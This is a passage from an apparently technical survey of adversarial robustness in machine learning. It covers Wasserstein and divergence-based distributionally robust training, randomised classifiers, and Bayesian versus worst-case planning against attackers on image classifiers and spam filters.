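A limit on $W_\infty$ gives adversarial training exactly:

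$$\max_{Q:\, W_\infty(P,Q) \le \epsilon} \mathbb{E}_Q[L] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_P\Big[\max_{x' \in \mathcal{B}_\epsilon(x)} L(\theta, x', y)\Big].$$

If the attacker moves every input to the worst point in its ball, he produces a $Q$ within the limit, so the left side is at least the right. Conversely, every $Q$ within the limit has a plan that keeps each input inside its own ball, where the loss is at most the maximum over that ball, so the left side is also at most the right.

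Staib and Jegelka stated this equivalence in a 2017 workshop paper, and later work made the conditions precise. *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) proves it for losses that are continuous or take finitely many values. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) also states it as a theorem. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) shows that the attacker can reach the maximum error rate with a fixed map that moves each input by at most $\epsilon$, so the attack distribution for each input is a point mass. *Adversarial flows* (2024) defines the distance so that the attacker cannot change labels.

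The equivalence is useful against attacks on training data as well as attacks on a finished model. Suppose an attacker has moved each training input by at most $\epsilon$. Wasserstein distance is symmetric, so the clean distribution is also within $\epsilon$ of the corrupted one. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2021) uses this to show that adversarial training on the corrupted data minimizes an upper bound on the ordinary loss on clean data.

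### Limiting the average movement

If the defender limits $W_2$ instead, the attacker has one budget for the whole dataset. He can skip the images that the classifier already gets wrong and move others by more than $\epsilon$. Any attack that satisfies the $W_\infty$ limit also satisfies the $W_2$ limit with the same $\epsilon$, so the $W_2$ attacker can do at least as much damage.

*Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a formula for how an attacker should divide a small budget among images when distances between them are $\ell_\infty$ distances. Let $g(x)$ be the sum of the absolute values of the loss gradient at $x$. The best $W_2$ attack moves each image by an amount proportional to $g(x)$ and raises the average loss by about $\epsilon \sqrt{\mathbb{E}[g^2]}$, whereas the $W_\infty$ attack moves every image by $\epsilon$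 and raises the average loss by about $\epsilon\, \mathbb{E}[g]$. For two images with $g = 1$ and $g = 3$, the $W_2$ attack moves them by $0.45\epsilon$ and $1.34\epsilon$ and raises the average loss by about $2.24\epsilon$, compared with $2\epsilon$ if both moved equally.

The difference is much larger on real networks. Bai and colleagues tested a CIFAR10 network trained with TRADES, which penalizes differences between predictions on clean and attacked images. The network classified 57.05% of images correctly under the $W_\infty$ attack and 42.99% under the $W_2$ attack, with the same limit of 8/255. Training it further against $W_2$ attacks, for at most 20 passes through the data, raised these figures to 59.99% and 50.53%. For three other networks, originally trained on extra or synthetic images, this further training raised accuracy under the $W_2$ attack but lowered accuracy under the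 $W_\infty$ attack by 1.4 to 3.1 percentage points.

A shared budget makes sense if one attacker makes all the changes and either has limited resources or wants to keep the total change small enough to avoid notice. It makes less sense if unrelated people send the inputs, since one person making a smaller change doesn't allow another to make a bigger one.

When only the average size of an attack is limited, the worst distribution for an input need not be a point mass. Suppose the loss on a single image is 1 if the attacker moves it by at least 2 and 0 otherwise, and the average squared movement may not exceed 1. A fixed attack can then move the image by at most 1, so it causes no loss. But if the attacker moves the image by 2 with probability 1/4 and otherwise leaves it alone, the average squared movement is 1 and the expected loss is 1/4. The point-mass result for the ball depends on a limit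 that applies to each attack separately.

### Charging the attacker for movement

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, replace the limit with a price. The attacker pays $\alpha$ per unit of a cost $c(x', x)$, usually the squared distance, and the defender minimizes the average over the training set of

$$\phi_\alpha(\theta, x, y) = \max_{x'} \big\{ L(\theta, x', y) - \alpha\, c(x', x) \big\}.$$

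Each input is now a separate problem again, so the attacker has a best reply that is a point mass. (Ye and Zhu's sampler draws attacks with density proportional to the exponential of the same difference, whereas Sinha and colleagues look for its maximum.)

The price also gives a bound for an attacker with a budget. Let $W_c(P,Q)$ be the lowest average cost of turning $P$ into $Q$, and suppose the attacker's budget is $\kappa$. For any price $\alpha$, the loss he causes is at most $\alpha\kappa$ plus the average of $L - \alpha c$ under his plan, and that average is at most $\mathbb{E}_P[\phi_\alpha]$. Sinha and colleagues use a duality theorem to show that the best such bound is exact:

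$$\max_{Q:\, W_c(P,Q) \le \kappa} \mathbb{E}_Q[L] = \min_{\alpha \ge 0} \big\{ \alpha\kappa + \mathbb{E}_P[\phi_\alpha] \big\}.$$

In the one-image example, a penalty of 1/4 exactly offsets the gain from an attack, so $\phi_\alpha$ is 0 and the bound is 1/4. This equals the damage that the randomizing attacker causes.

Penalizing larger perturbations also makes the search for attacks easier. PGD may miss the highest peak of the loss in a perturbation ball. With a penalty $\alpha c$, if the loss is smooth enough and the weight $\alpha$ is large enough, the curvature of the penalty outweighs that of the loss, so $L - \alpha c$ has a single peak that ordinary gradient steps find. This requires smooth activation functions, the nonlinear functions applied inside a network. For networks with ReLUs, a common activation with a kink at zero, finding the worst input is NP-hard, which means no efficient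 method is known or expected. In their MNIST experiment, Sinha and colleagues used a smooth alternative and found that the single-peak condition held for 98% of the training images. Training took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other forms of adversarial training.

Their guarantee covers data that the defender has not seen. If the loss is bounded, then with probability at least $1 - e^{-t}$ over the draw of $n$ training examples,

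$$\max_{Q:\, W_c(P,Q) \le \kappa} \mathbb{E}_Q[L] \;\le\; \alpha\kappa + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \phi_\alpha(\theta, x_i, y_i) + \varepsilon_n(t)$$

for every $\theta$, $\alpha$ and $\kappa$ at once, where $P$ is the true data distribution. The bound is tightest when $\kappa$ equals the average cost of the attacks that the defender finds on her own training data. The error term $\varepsilon_n(t)$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$ but grows with the complexity of the network. Sinha and colleagues concede that it may be too large for practical use where security is critical, and they leave it out when they plot the certificate against measured losses.

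A defender can avoid the error term by applying the same bound to a labeled test set. This limits the average loss that any attack within the budget can cause on those examples. It also limits the error rate, because a classifier that misclassifies an input gives the correct label a probability of at most 1/2, which means a loss of at least 0.69 on that input. If the certified average loss is 0.1, at most about 14% of the test inputs can be misclassified under attack, though the certificate doesn't show which ones.

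These guarantees hold only for small attacks. When the penalty is low enough to allow large changes, the objective no longer has a single peak and the method becomes a heuristic search like PGD. Sinha and colleagues found that it did worse than the other heuristics in this setting. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (2026) uses optimal transport to derive central limit theorems for adversarial training, which describe how its results vary across random training samples.

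### Adversarial distributional training

Dong, Deng and colleagues wanted the attacker to keep a distribution, so that the defender would train on varied attacks and not only on those that one search method finds. They added a reward for spread:

$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^N \max_{q_i} \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim q_i}\big[L(\theta, x', y_i)\big] + \lambda H(q_i) \Big\}, \qquad H(q) = -\int q(x') \log q(x')\, dx'.$$

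Each $q_i$ is a distribution on the ball around $x_i$, $H$ is its entropy, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the reward. As a distribution on the ball shrinks toward a point, its entropy falls to minus infinity, so for any positive $\lambda$ the attacker avoids a point mass.

If he may use any density on the ball, the optimum has a simple form. Define

$$q^*(x') = \frac{e^{L(\theta, x', y)/\lambda}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \int_{\mathcal{B}_\epsilon(x)} e^{L(\theta, u, y)/\lambda}\, du.$$

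Taking logarithms gives $L = \lambda \log q^* + \lambda \log Z$. Substituting this into the attacker's objective gives

$$\mathbb{E}_q[L] + \lambda H(q) = \lambda \log Z - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(q \,\Vert\, q^*).$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence is zero when $q = q^*$ and positive otherwise, so $q^*$ is the attacker's best choice and $\lambda \log Z$ is the loss the defender minimizes.

The noisy gradient search of Gallego and colleagues samples from the same family, with $\lambda = 1$ and without restricting attacks to a ball. Dong, Deng and colleagues use $\lambda = 0.01$, which raises the density $e^L$ to the hundredth power. An input that was 9 times as likely as another becomes about $10^{95}$ times as likely. Even a power of 100 is too low for the earlier MNIST example, where attacks from the tiny damaging region outnumber the others only above a power of about 180.

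In practice Dong, Deng and colleagues do not compute $q^*$ but fit a more manageable distribution, in one of three ways:

- The explicit version gives every image its own Gaussian, with a mean and standard deviation for each pixel. It passes each draw through the tanh function, which lies between −1 and 1, and multiplies by $\epsilon$, so the result always stays in the $\ell_\infty$ ball. The defender fits the means and standard deviations by seven gradient steps with five random draws at each, which takes about five times as long as PGD with the same number of steps.
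- The amortized version trains a second network to produce the means and standard deviations from the image, so that she doesn't have to fit them separately for each one.
- The implicit version feeds the image and random noise to a generator network that outputs the change directly. Its density has no formula, so the defender raises a lower bound on the entropy instead.

By the identity above, the best distribution within a restricted family is the one with the smallest $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\Vert\, q^*)$. The explicit version varies each pixel independently, so it can't represent an attacker who chooses between two quite different patterns that each span the whole image. The generator in the implicit version could, but Dong, Deng and colleagues found that the implicit version gave roughly the same robustness as the amortized version.

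As evidence of variety, they report that attacks drawn from the explicit distribution were on average 1.95 apart in $\ell_2$ distance, compared with 1.56 for PGD attacks from random starting points. But two images drawn uniformly from the same ball would be only about 1.42 apart, so this measure also rises when attacks push pixels toward the edge of the ball. Varying $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 gives more direct support, since robustness generally improved as $\lambda$ increased, then fell when $\lambda$ was too large.

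Dong, Deng and colleagues call their framework "essentially different" from distributionally robust optimization, because they choose a distribution for each input and do not model changes in the data distribution. The contrast is weaker than it sounds. If every input gets a distribution on its own ball, the altered inputs together follow a data distribution within $W_\infty$ distance $\epsilon$ of the original, so without the entropy term the method solves the $W_\infty$ problem. The entropy term then acts as a penalty on some of the attacks in that set. Since

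$$H(q) = \log(\text{volume of the ball}) - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\Vert\, u),$$

where $u$ is the uniform distribution on the ball, rewarding entropy is the same as charging the attacker for moving away from uniform noise.

### A set around the defender's own forecast

Uniform noise is a poor forecast of an intelligent attacker. A defender who has a better one, $p_0$, can put it in place of $u$. She trusts it roughly, and wants protection in case the true attack distribution $q$ is somewhat different. The attacker then maximizes

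$$\mathbb{E}_q[L] - \frac{1}{\gamma}\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\Vert\, p_0), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(q \,\Vert\, p_0) = \mathbb{E}_q\Big[\log \frac{q}{p_0}\Big].$$

A larger $\gamma$ means she trusts the forecast less. It is an inverse temperature, the reciprocal of the previous method's $\lambda$, and it has the same role as Ding and colleagues' $\gamma$.

To solve the problem, define $q_\gamma = p_0\, e^{\gamma L} / \mathbb{E}_{p_0}[e^{\gamma L}]$. For any $q$,

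$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\Vert\, q_\gamma) = \mathrm{KL}(q \,\Vert\, p_0) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_q[L] + \log \mathbb{E}_{p_0}\big[e^{\gamma L}\big].$$

Dividing by $\gamma$ and rearranging gives

$$\mathbb{E}_q[L] - \frac{1}{\gamma}\mathrm{KL}(q \,\Vert\, p_0) = \frac{1}{\gamma}\log \mathbb{E}_{p_0}\big[e^{\gamma L}\big] - \frac{1}{\gamma}\mathrm{KL}(q \,\Vert\, q_\gamma).$$

The last term disappears when $q = q_\gamma$, so the defender minimizes the exponentially weighted loss

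$$\frac{1}{\gamma}\log \mathbb{E}_{p_0}\big[e^{\gamma L}\big].$$

As $\gamma$ approaches 0, this formula becomes the average loss under her forecast. As $\gamma$ grows, it approaches the largest loss among attacks she gave positive probability. At $\gamma = -1$, it is the exact Bayesian objective.

In the two-model example, where model 1 does badly only under attack B, the exponentially weighted losses at $\gamma = 1$ are 0.874 for model 1 and 0.884 for model 2. At $\gamma = 2$ they are 1.242 and 0.888. The preferred model changes from model 1 to model 2 at $\gamma \approx 1.02$.

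The defender may find it more natural to set a limit $\kappa$ on the divergence than to choose $\gamma$. The worst expected loss is then

$$\max_{q:\, \mathrm{KL}(q \Vert p_0) \le \kappa} \mathbb{E}_q[L] = \min_{\gamma > 0} \Big\{ \frac{1}{\gamma} \log \mathbb{E}_{p_0}\big[e^{\gamma L}\big] + \frac{\kappa}{\gamma} \Big\},$$

so each model gets its own $\gamma$. In the example the preference changes at a $\kappa$ of about 0.13. Within that limit, an attacker facing model 1 can raise the probability of B from 0.2 to about 0.42. The defender can thus ask herself whether her estimate for B could be off by that much, which is easier to judge than a value of $\gamma$.

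An attack with probability zero under $p_0$ has probability zero under every $q$ at a finite divergence, so this kind of ambiguity set lets the attacker reweight the attacks in the forecast but not add new ones. Sinha and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer Wasserstein sets, which include inputs that the original distribution never produces. *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2020) also finds close links between Wasserstein sets and adversarial training, but no strong theoretical link for sets based on divergences. Both papers put the set around the data distribution. A divergence set around an attack distribution that covers the whole ball does lead to adversarial training as $\gamma$ grows, at least if the loss is continuous.

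It can take a very large $\gamma$ or $\kappa$ to get there. To concentrate on a region that has probability $A$ under the forecast, the attacker needs a divergence of $-\log A$. For the damaging region in the MNIST example, which fills $10^{-784}$ of the ball, that is about 1,805 with a uniform forecast. A defender who allows for a divergence that large is allowing for much more than small errors in her forecast. A modest $\kappa$ helps her more if her simulator already searches for damaging inputs, so that the attacks she fears are not extremely rare under $p_0$. *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences* (2026) studies distances that combine the two approaches, letting the attacker both move and reweight inputs.

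The size of the set also matters for a theorem in *Survival of the Fittest Perturbations* (Dong, Yu and colleagues, 2024), a paper on uncertainty-aware training by a different group. Their method starts from a PGD attack and varies the image's representation inside the network by changing the mean and spread of each feature channel. The revised version draws eight variants per image, scores each by how far it shifts the network's prediction from its prediction on a harmless reference image, and trains on the top two. It also uses the top four to adjust the distribution it draws from next. The variants need not correspond to any image in the perturbation ball, so this is not an attack distribution in the sense used by Arce and colleagues, who describe the group's 2024 work as heuristic.

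Dong, Yu and colleagues prove that the expected score of the selected variants is at most the worst expected score over a Kullback-Leibler ball around a standard Gaussian. With their settings and 256 feature statistics per image, the radius is about 99,000. A ball this large contains distributions concentrated on regions that have probability $e^{-99{,}000}$ under that Gaussian, so the bound is practically the maximum score. The theorem formally connects the method to distributional robustness, but the bound is too loose to explain why the method would protect a classifier.

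### One distribution or a set

However uncertain a Bayesian defender is, she ends up with one attack distribution. Suppose that, in the two-model example, one analyst gives attack B a probability of 0.1 and another gives it 0.6, and both keep the other two possibilities in the ratio 5 to 3. If the defender trusts them equally, she averages their forecasts and gives B a probability of 0.35. Her expected losses are then 0.79 for model 1 and 0.88 for model 2, so she picks model 1.

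A robust defender keeps both forecasts and judges each model by whichever forecast gives it the higher expected loss. For both models that is the second analyst's forecast, with expected losses of 1.26 for model 1 and 0.89 for model 2, so the defender picks model 2. If she learned that the first analyst is usually right, she would still pick model 2 unless she dropped the second forecast, whereas the Bayesian would shift weight to the first analyst. According to Bai and colleagues, economists study the robust rule as multi-prior preferences, an idea that goes back to a 1989 paper by Gilboa and Schmeidler.

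We can't always tell from the training objective whether a defender is robust or Bayesian. A robust defender can use the exponentially weighted loss at $\gamma = 1$ to protect against errors in $p_0$. As in the earlier calculation for uniform noise, the same loss is also the exact Bayesian objective of a defender who is sure that the attacker draws inputs with density proportional to $p_0\, e^L$. The two defenders would train identical classifiers, although only the Bayesian defender holds a definite belief about the attacker.

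Worst-case training can also have a Bayesian counterpart in which the data distribution doesn't depend on the model. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) draws on minimax theorems for problems with two classes and no restriction on the form of the classifier. Under these theorems, the defender and attacker can optimize in either order without changing the resulting loss. There is then an attacked data distribution, within $W_\infty$ distance $\epsilon$ of the original, on which the lowest possible expected loss equals the lowest achievable worst-case loss. A Bayesian who was certain of that distribution would expect the same loss as the robust defender. A network of fixed size can't represent every classifier, so the order may matter in practice, and the worst attack may still depend on the parameters the defender chooses.

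## When should a defender plan for the worst attack rather than the expected one?

A defender has most reason to plan for the worst attack when she knows little about the attacker and he can study her model before he acts. Planning for the expected attack makes most sense when she has good evidence about attackers and protecting against rare attacks would leave her much more vulnerable to common ones. Most defenders are somewhere between these two situations.

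### The case for the worst attack

The worst-case loss over a perturbation ball bounds the expected loss from every attacker who stays in the ball, whatever his goals, knowledge or skill. The defender therefore needs no data on past attacks, which may not exist for a new system. The bound also still holds if attackers adapt to her defense within the ball. A forecast based on last year's fraud can become wrong, because a filter that stops the common frauds gives fraudsters a reason to try others. A Bayesian can forecast this switch by letting her attack distribution depend on the model, but then she has to predict how people will respond to a defense that nobody has used yet.

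The attacker also usually moves second. Rios Insua and colleagues favor the Bayesian approach, but they concede that assuming a fully informed attacker can be useful when the defender trains her system first, because the attacker then has time to observe and learn about it. They add that attackers, except perhaps insiders, almost never know everything about a system.

Planning for weaker attacks also makes it easy to overestimate a model's safety. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) point out that a test set gives an unbiased estimate of the expected loss, but any particular attack can only underestimate the worst-case loss. A model may do well against an attack because few damaging inputs exist or because the attack fails to find them. Uesato and colleagues call the gap between the true and measured worst-case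 loss the model's obscurity to that attack.

They attacked several published defenses with a search method that doesn't need gradients. It shifts the whole image slightly in random directions and records how the model's scores change. One defense for CIFAR10 fell from 75% accuracy to below 10%, and one for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, fell from 75% to 0%. The same attack barely reduced the 47% accuracy of a network trained with PGD.

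A Bayesian defender trains on simulated attacks, and training can reduce the damage from those attacks by making damaging inputs harder for the simulator to find without removing them. Adversarial training has the same problem in principle, because its guarantee applies to the true maximum loss, which PGD may miss. Unless the defender can prove a bound on that maximum, she knows only that one kind of search found nothing worse.

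### The case for the expected attack

Adversarial risk analysts object that common knowledge rarely holds in fraud, spam or malware detection, where both sides hide what they know. This is a strong objection to methods that compute the attacker's best reply from his supposed costs. It is a weaker objection to worst-case planning, because the defender doesn't need to know what the attacker wants. She plans as if he knew her parameters and wanted to maximize her loss, so if he knows less or wants something else, she loses no more than she planned for.

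Real attacks may also fall outside a norm ball. Rios Insua and colleagues cite calls for more realistic attack models, such as adversarial patches, which change a small part of an image by a large amount. In their spam test, adding one word common in legitimate mail raised the share of spam that a standard filter missed from 19% to 50%. A worst-case planner can instead take the maximum over a different set, such as all messages with one added word.

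That answer works for small sets. But a set that contains every plausible attack may also contain inputs that belong to another class. If the spammer may change enough words, he can turn an advertisement into an ordinary letter, which no filter can distinguish from a genuine one by the text alone. A worst-case planner must either include a change in the set or exclude it, and treats all included changes alike, whereas a Bayesian can include a drastic change and give it a low probability.

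The remaining objection is that preparing for improbable attacks uses up resources. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, note that an attacker who faces no penalty for altering images would alter every one a self-driving car's camera might receive on any trip, and call this scenario highly unrealistic. In the two-model example, the worst-case rule picks model 2 to guard against attack B, which has a probability of only 0.2. This halves the worst-case loss but raises the expected loss from 0.51 to 0.88.

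The defender might still want model 2 if a failure under B meant a car crash. A Bayesian would include the harm from the crash in the loss. If she raised model 1's loss under B from 2.0 to 3.9, model 2 would also have the lower expected loss. So severe harm alone doesn't require a worst-case rule, as long as she can estimate both the harm and its probability. When the probability is little more than a guess, the worst-case rule has the advantage of not using it.

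### A defender who can randomize

A defender can sometimes get a better guarantee by choosing her model at random. Suppose she has two spam filters, one that catches misspelled words and another that catches innocent words added as padding. The spammer can use either trick, and she loses 1 if his message gets through.

| | Misspelled words | Added words |
|---|---|---|
| Filter for misspellings | 0 | 1 |
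| Filter for added words | 1 | 0 |

If she installs one filter and the spammer sees which, he uses the trick it misses, so her worst-case loss is 1 whichever filter she chooses. Suppose instead that she picks a filter at random for each message, choosing the misspelling filter with probability $p$. Misspelled spam then gets through with probability $1-p$ and padded spam with probability $p$. The larger of these probabilities is smallest at $p = 1/2$, where her expected loss is at most 0.5. This holds even if the spammer knows $p$, as long as he can't see which filter she picked.

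In equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing only its own plan, the spammer has to randomize too. If he always misspelled words, she would always use the filter for misspellings. If he uses each trick half the time, either filter lets through half his spam, so she gains nothing by switching.

Both sides know that the spammer wants his spam to get through, yet the correct forecast of his behavior gives each trick a probability of 1/2. So the argument that common knowledge reduces the attack distribution to zeros and ones depends on whether the attacker sees the defender's actual choice. It works if he does and has a single best reply. If her choice is hidden, she can know everything about his goals and beliefs and still face a random attack.

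The guarantee of 0.5 is also only an average. If the spammer needs just one copy of a message to arrive and sends ten, with a fresh draw for each, he succeeds with probability $1 - (1/2)^{10}$, about 99.9%. *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) mentions this kind of repeated attack but studies the average error.

### Least favorable priors

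In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald connected worst-case planning with Bayesian decisions. Suppose the defender knows that attacks follow a distribution $\pi$ and picks the defense with the lowest expected loss. The distribution that makes this lowest loss as large as possible is the least favorable prior. Under suitable conditions,

$$\min_{\mu} \max_{a} \; \mathbb{E}_{d \sim \mu}[L(d,a)] \;=\; \max_{\pi} \min_{d} \; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[L(d,a)],$$

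where $d$ is a defense, $a$ is an attack and $\mu$ is the defender's distribution over defenses. The left side is the best guarantee she can get by randomizing. The right side is the expected loss of a Bayesian who holds the least favorable prior. When the two are equal, the best worst-case defense is also optimal for that Bayesian.

The right side can never exceed the left, because an average over attacks is at most the maximum. For the two sides to be equal, the defender must be able to randomize. In the spam example, the left side is 1 and the right side is 0.5 if the defender can use only single filters. With randomization, equality holds for any finite list of defenses and attacks. For infinite lists, it also requires technical conditions, such as a loss that varies continuously over a closed and bounded set of attacks. Without them, a least favorable prior may not exist. A standard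 example is estimating the mean of normally distributed data under squared error when the mean could be any real number. The sample average has the best worst-case loss, but it isn't the optimal estimate under any prior that is a genuine probability distribution.

In the two-model example, the defender can lower her worst-case loss from 1.0 to 0.96 by using model 1 about 5% of the time instead of always using model 2. The least favorable prior assigns a probability of 0.58 to attack A, 0.42 to attack B and 0 to no attack, whereas her own forecast assigned 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. She can then ask whether she believes that an attack is certain and that B is about twice as likely as she had forecast.

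This gives worst-case planning a second Bayesian interpretation. In the first, the attacker's point mass changed with the model, from B against model 1 to A against model 2. The least favorable prior stays the same whichever model the defender uses, and it usually spreads probability over several attacks.

However, the prior doesn't fully determine the defense. Both models have an expected loss of 0.96 under this prior, so a Bayesian defender would have no reason to avoid using model 1 alone, even though its worst-case loss is 2.0. She needs the worst-case criterion to choose the right mixture.

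### Randomized classifiers

Pinot and colleagues prove that randomizing helps against an attacker who incurs a small penalty for attacking. Their defender chooses a classifier for two classes, and the attacker can move each input by a limited distance. His penalty depends on either the share of inputs he moves or the average distance. Because of the penalty, he alters only inputs near the boundary between the classes, where he can change the classifier's answer. The defender's best reply is to change her answers in the region where the altered inputs land, which gives the attacker a reason to attack elsewhere. They show that this cycle never ends, so the game has no equilibrium in which both sides use fixed strategies.

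They also prove that a defender can improve on any single classifier by randomizing. She finds the optimal attack on that classifier, trains a second classifier as the best reply to the attack, and chooses between the two at random. If she chooses the first with high enough probability, the mixture has a strictly lower worst-case loss than the first alone, after subtracting the attacker's penalty.

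In *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) let the attacker randomize too and drop the penalty. They prove the analogue of Wald's equality: the lowest worst-case loss a randomizing defender can approach equals the largest loss an attacker can force without seeing her choice. The loss must be bounded and must not jump upward as an input moves away from a point. Under these conditions, an optimal attack always exists. An optimal defense exists under further conditions on the parameters, and otherwise the defender can get as close to the optimum as she likes. The theorem covers the error rate of ordinary networks, but it covers the negative log-likelihood only if that loss is kept bounded.

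In their example, half the inputs are at 0 and have the label −1. The rest have the label +1 and are split evenly between −1 and 1. The attacker can move an input by up to 1. One classifier outputs +1 only to the left of −0.5, and the other only to the right of 0.5. The attacker can make either one wrong on every input. If the defender picks one at random, the attacker has to move each input at 0 either left or right, which fools only one of the two classifiers, so the error rate falls from 1 to 3/4.

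But a classifier that always answers −1 would be wrong only half the time, so a single classifier outside the original pair beats the mixture. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that with two classes, for any randomized classifier, some deterministic one does at least as well in the worst case. Let $r(x)$ be the probability that the randomized classifier gives label 1. The defender can reproduce this classifier by drawing a threshold $t$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and answering 1 when $r(x) > t$. If the true label is 1, the attacker pushes $r$ down to its lowest value in the ball, $r_{\min}$, and the randomized classifier is wrong with probability $1 - r_{\min}$. The same attack fools every fixed threshold $t \ge r_{\min}$, a share $1 - r_{\min}$ of all thresholds. The same argument works for the other label. The randomized classifier's worst-case error rate is therefore the average of the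 fixed thresholds' worst-case error rates, and at least one threshold does as well as the average.

*The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* reaches a similar conclusion for two classes. An equilibrium with fixed strategies exists if the defender can divide the input space however she likes. This is consistent with the result of Pinot and colleagues because only their attacker incurs a penalty.

Randomizing still helps a defender with a limited choice of classifiers. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues give a problem in which no linear classifier has a worst-case error rate below 1/3, but choosing between two of them with equal probability lowers it to 1/4. Randomizing helps when an attacker can fool each classifier separately but has no single input that fools both. With more than two classes, it can help even if the defender may use any classifier. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass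 Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) constructs data distributions on which randomizing significantly lowers the best achievable error rate.

In practice the gains have been doubtful. Pinot and colleagues reported 55% accuracy under attack on CIFAR10 for a mixture of two networks, against 42% for adversarial training. They used a version of PGD that attacks the average of the two networks' raw scores. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, showed why attacks of this kind can fail. When PGD attacks the average loss of several linear classifiers, it follows a blend of their gradients, and the resulting perturbation may fool none of them, even when there are two classifiers and attacking just one would succeed half the time. Their own attack works through the networks one by one and keeps a change only if it doesn't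 raise the mixture's accuracy. Such mixtures were less robust to this attack than a single adversarially trained network.

*Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting* (2022) also retested the defense. When the attack averaged the networks' probabilities instead of their raw scores, the mixture's accuracy fell from 60.72% to 37.37%. This is another case in which a weak attack made a defense look safer than it was. It doesn't contradict the theorem of Pinot and colleagues, which concerns exact best replies that nobody can compute for real networks. Meunier and colleagues, who also used a gradient attack adapted to mixtures, reported a gain of just over one percentage point from training mixtures. Their training took four times as long as adversarial training when the mixture had two networks, and twelve times as long when it had four.

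### How wrong can the forecast be?

A defender who plans for the expected attack can calculate how much error in her forecast her choice can tolerate. The total variation distance between her forecast $p$ and the true attack distribution $q$ is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of attacks. If this distance is $\delta$, she can turn $p$ into $q$ by moving a share $\delta$ of the probability from some attacks to others. Each bit of probability she moves changes the loss by at most the difference between the largest and smallest losses, so

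$$\big|\mathbb{E}_p[L] - \mathbb{E}_q[L]\big| \le \delta\,(\max L - \min L).$$

To compare two models, the defender applies the bound to the difference between their losses. In the two-model example, model 2's loss minus model 1's is 0.7 with no attack, 0.8 under A and −1.1 under B. The expected difference is 0.37 in favor of model 1, and the range is 1.9, so model 1 remains the better choice for any error below $0.37/1.9 \approx 0.195$. At that limit, the most harmful error moves 0.195 of probability from A to B, which raises B's probability to about 0.395.

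This assumes the attacker behaves the same way toward both models. If he sees the model first, the defender's forecast could be too optimistic about model 1 and too pessimistic about model 2. The bounds for the two models then add, and the tolerable error falls to $0.37/(1.9 + 0.2) \approx 0.176$.

The bound is much less useful if some attack causes an enormous loss. If losses have a range of 20, an error of 0.05 can change the expected loss by 1. The bound is also nearly useless for distributions over individual images. A simulator that adds continuous noise gives any particular image a probability of zero, so its total variation distance from an attacker who always sends one image is 1, even if the simulator's samples look just like that image. The calculation works best for broad categories, such as no attack, attack A and attack B.

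### Sets of priors

A defender who can't settle on one prior can use robust Bayesian analysis. She writes down all the priors she considers reasonable and checks whether they lead to the same decision. If she thinks B's probability is between 0.1 and 0.3, and keeps the other two possibilities in their original ratio, model 1 is better for every prior in that range, so she can choose it without deciding which prior is right. If the priors lead to different decisions, she can collect more evidence about the attacker or choose the model whose highest expected loss over the set of priors is lowest. The second option uses the set as an ambiguity set, as in distributionally robust optimization.

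A common choice is the contamination set. The defender trusts her forecast $p_0$ with weight $1-\rho$ and allows any attack distribution at all for the remaining $\rho$. The highest expected loss over this set is

$$(1-\rho)\,\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[L] + \rho \max L.$$

This objective is the average loss at $\rho = 0$ and the worst-case loss at $\rho = 1$. In the two-model example, model 1 is better until $\rho$ reaches 0.27. The defender can also train on this objective by combining the loss on simulated attacks with the loss on PGD attacks. She still has to choose $\rho$, but she can interpret it as the weight she gives to the possibility that her forecast is useless.

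### Games with unknown attacker types

A defender may be unsure what the attacker wants but confident that he will pursue it cleverly. Bayesian games, in which players have private types, fit this case. *Bayesian Games for Adversarial Regression Problems* (Großhans, Sawade et al., 2013) applies them to regression, the prediction of a number. The attacker's goals conflict with the defender's but need not be exactly opposed, and the defender has a prior over the parts she doesn't know. The paper gives conditions under which the game has only one equilibrium, since with several the defender might not know which one to prepare for.

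*A Variational Inequality Approach to Bayesian Regression Games* (2021) uses the same kind of game. Only the attacker knows how much weight he puts on each data point, and his strategy is a rule that turns these weights into altered data. The learner knows the distribution of the weights but not their values, so she faces a distribution of attacks even when the attacker's rule is fixed.

In *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, Roussillon and Loiseau study the detection of spam, fraud and intrusions. An attacker of type $i$ gains $U^u_i(v)$ if he sends $v$ undetected and loses $U^d_i(v)$ if the defender catches him. The defender's payoff is the negative of the attacker's, minus a loss from false alarms on legitimate inputs. That loss doesn't depend on what the attacker sends, so the game has the same equilibria as a zero-sum game.

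In equilibrium, the defender maximizes the smallest expected payoff the attacker can force on her, averaged over attacker types with her prior. She is thus Bayesian about the attacker's goals but assumes the worst about his actions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) finds a similar guarantee in a related game, where the defender's equilibrium strategy keeps her expected payoff from falling below its equilibrium value, whatever the attacker does.

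The best defense in Roussillon and Loiseau's game is random, and it has a simple form. The defender sets a ceiling $G_i$ on what each type can expect to gain, and flags input $v$ with probability

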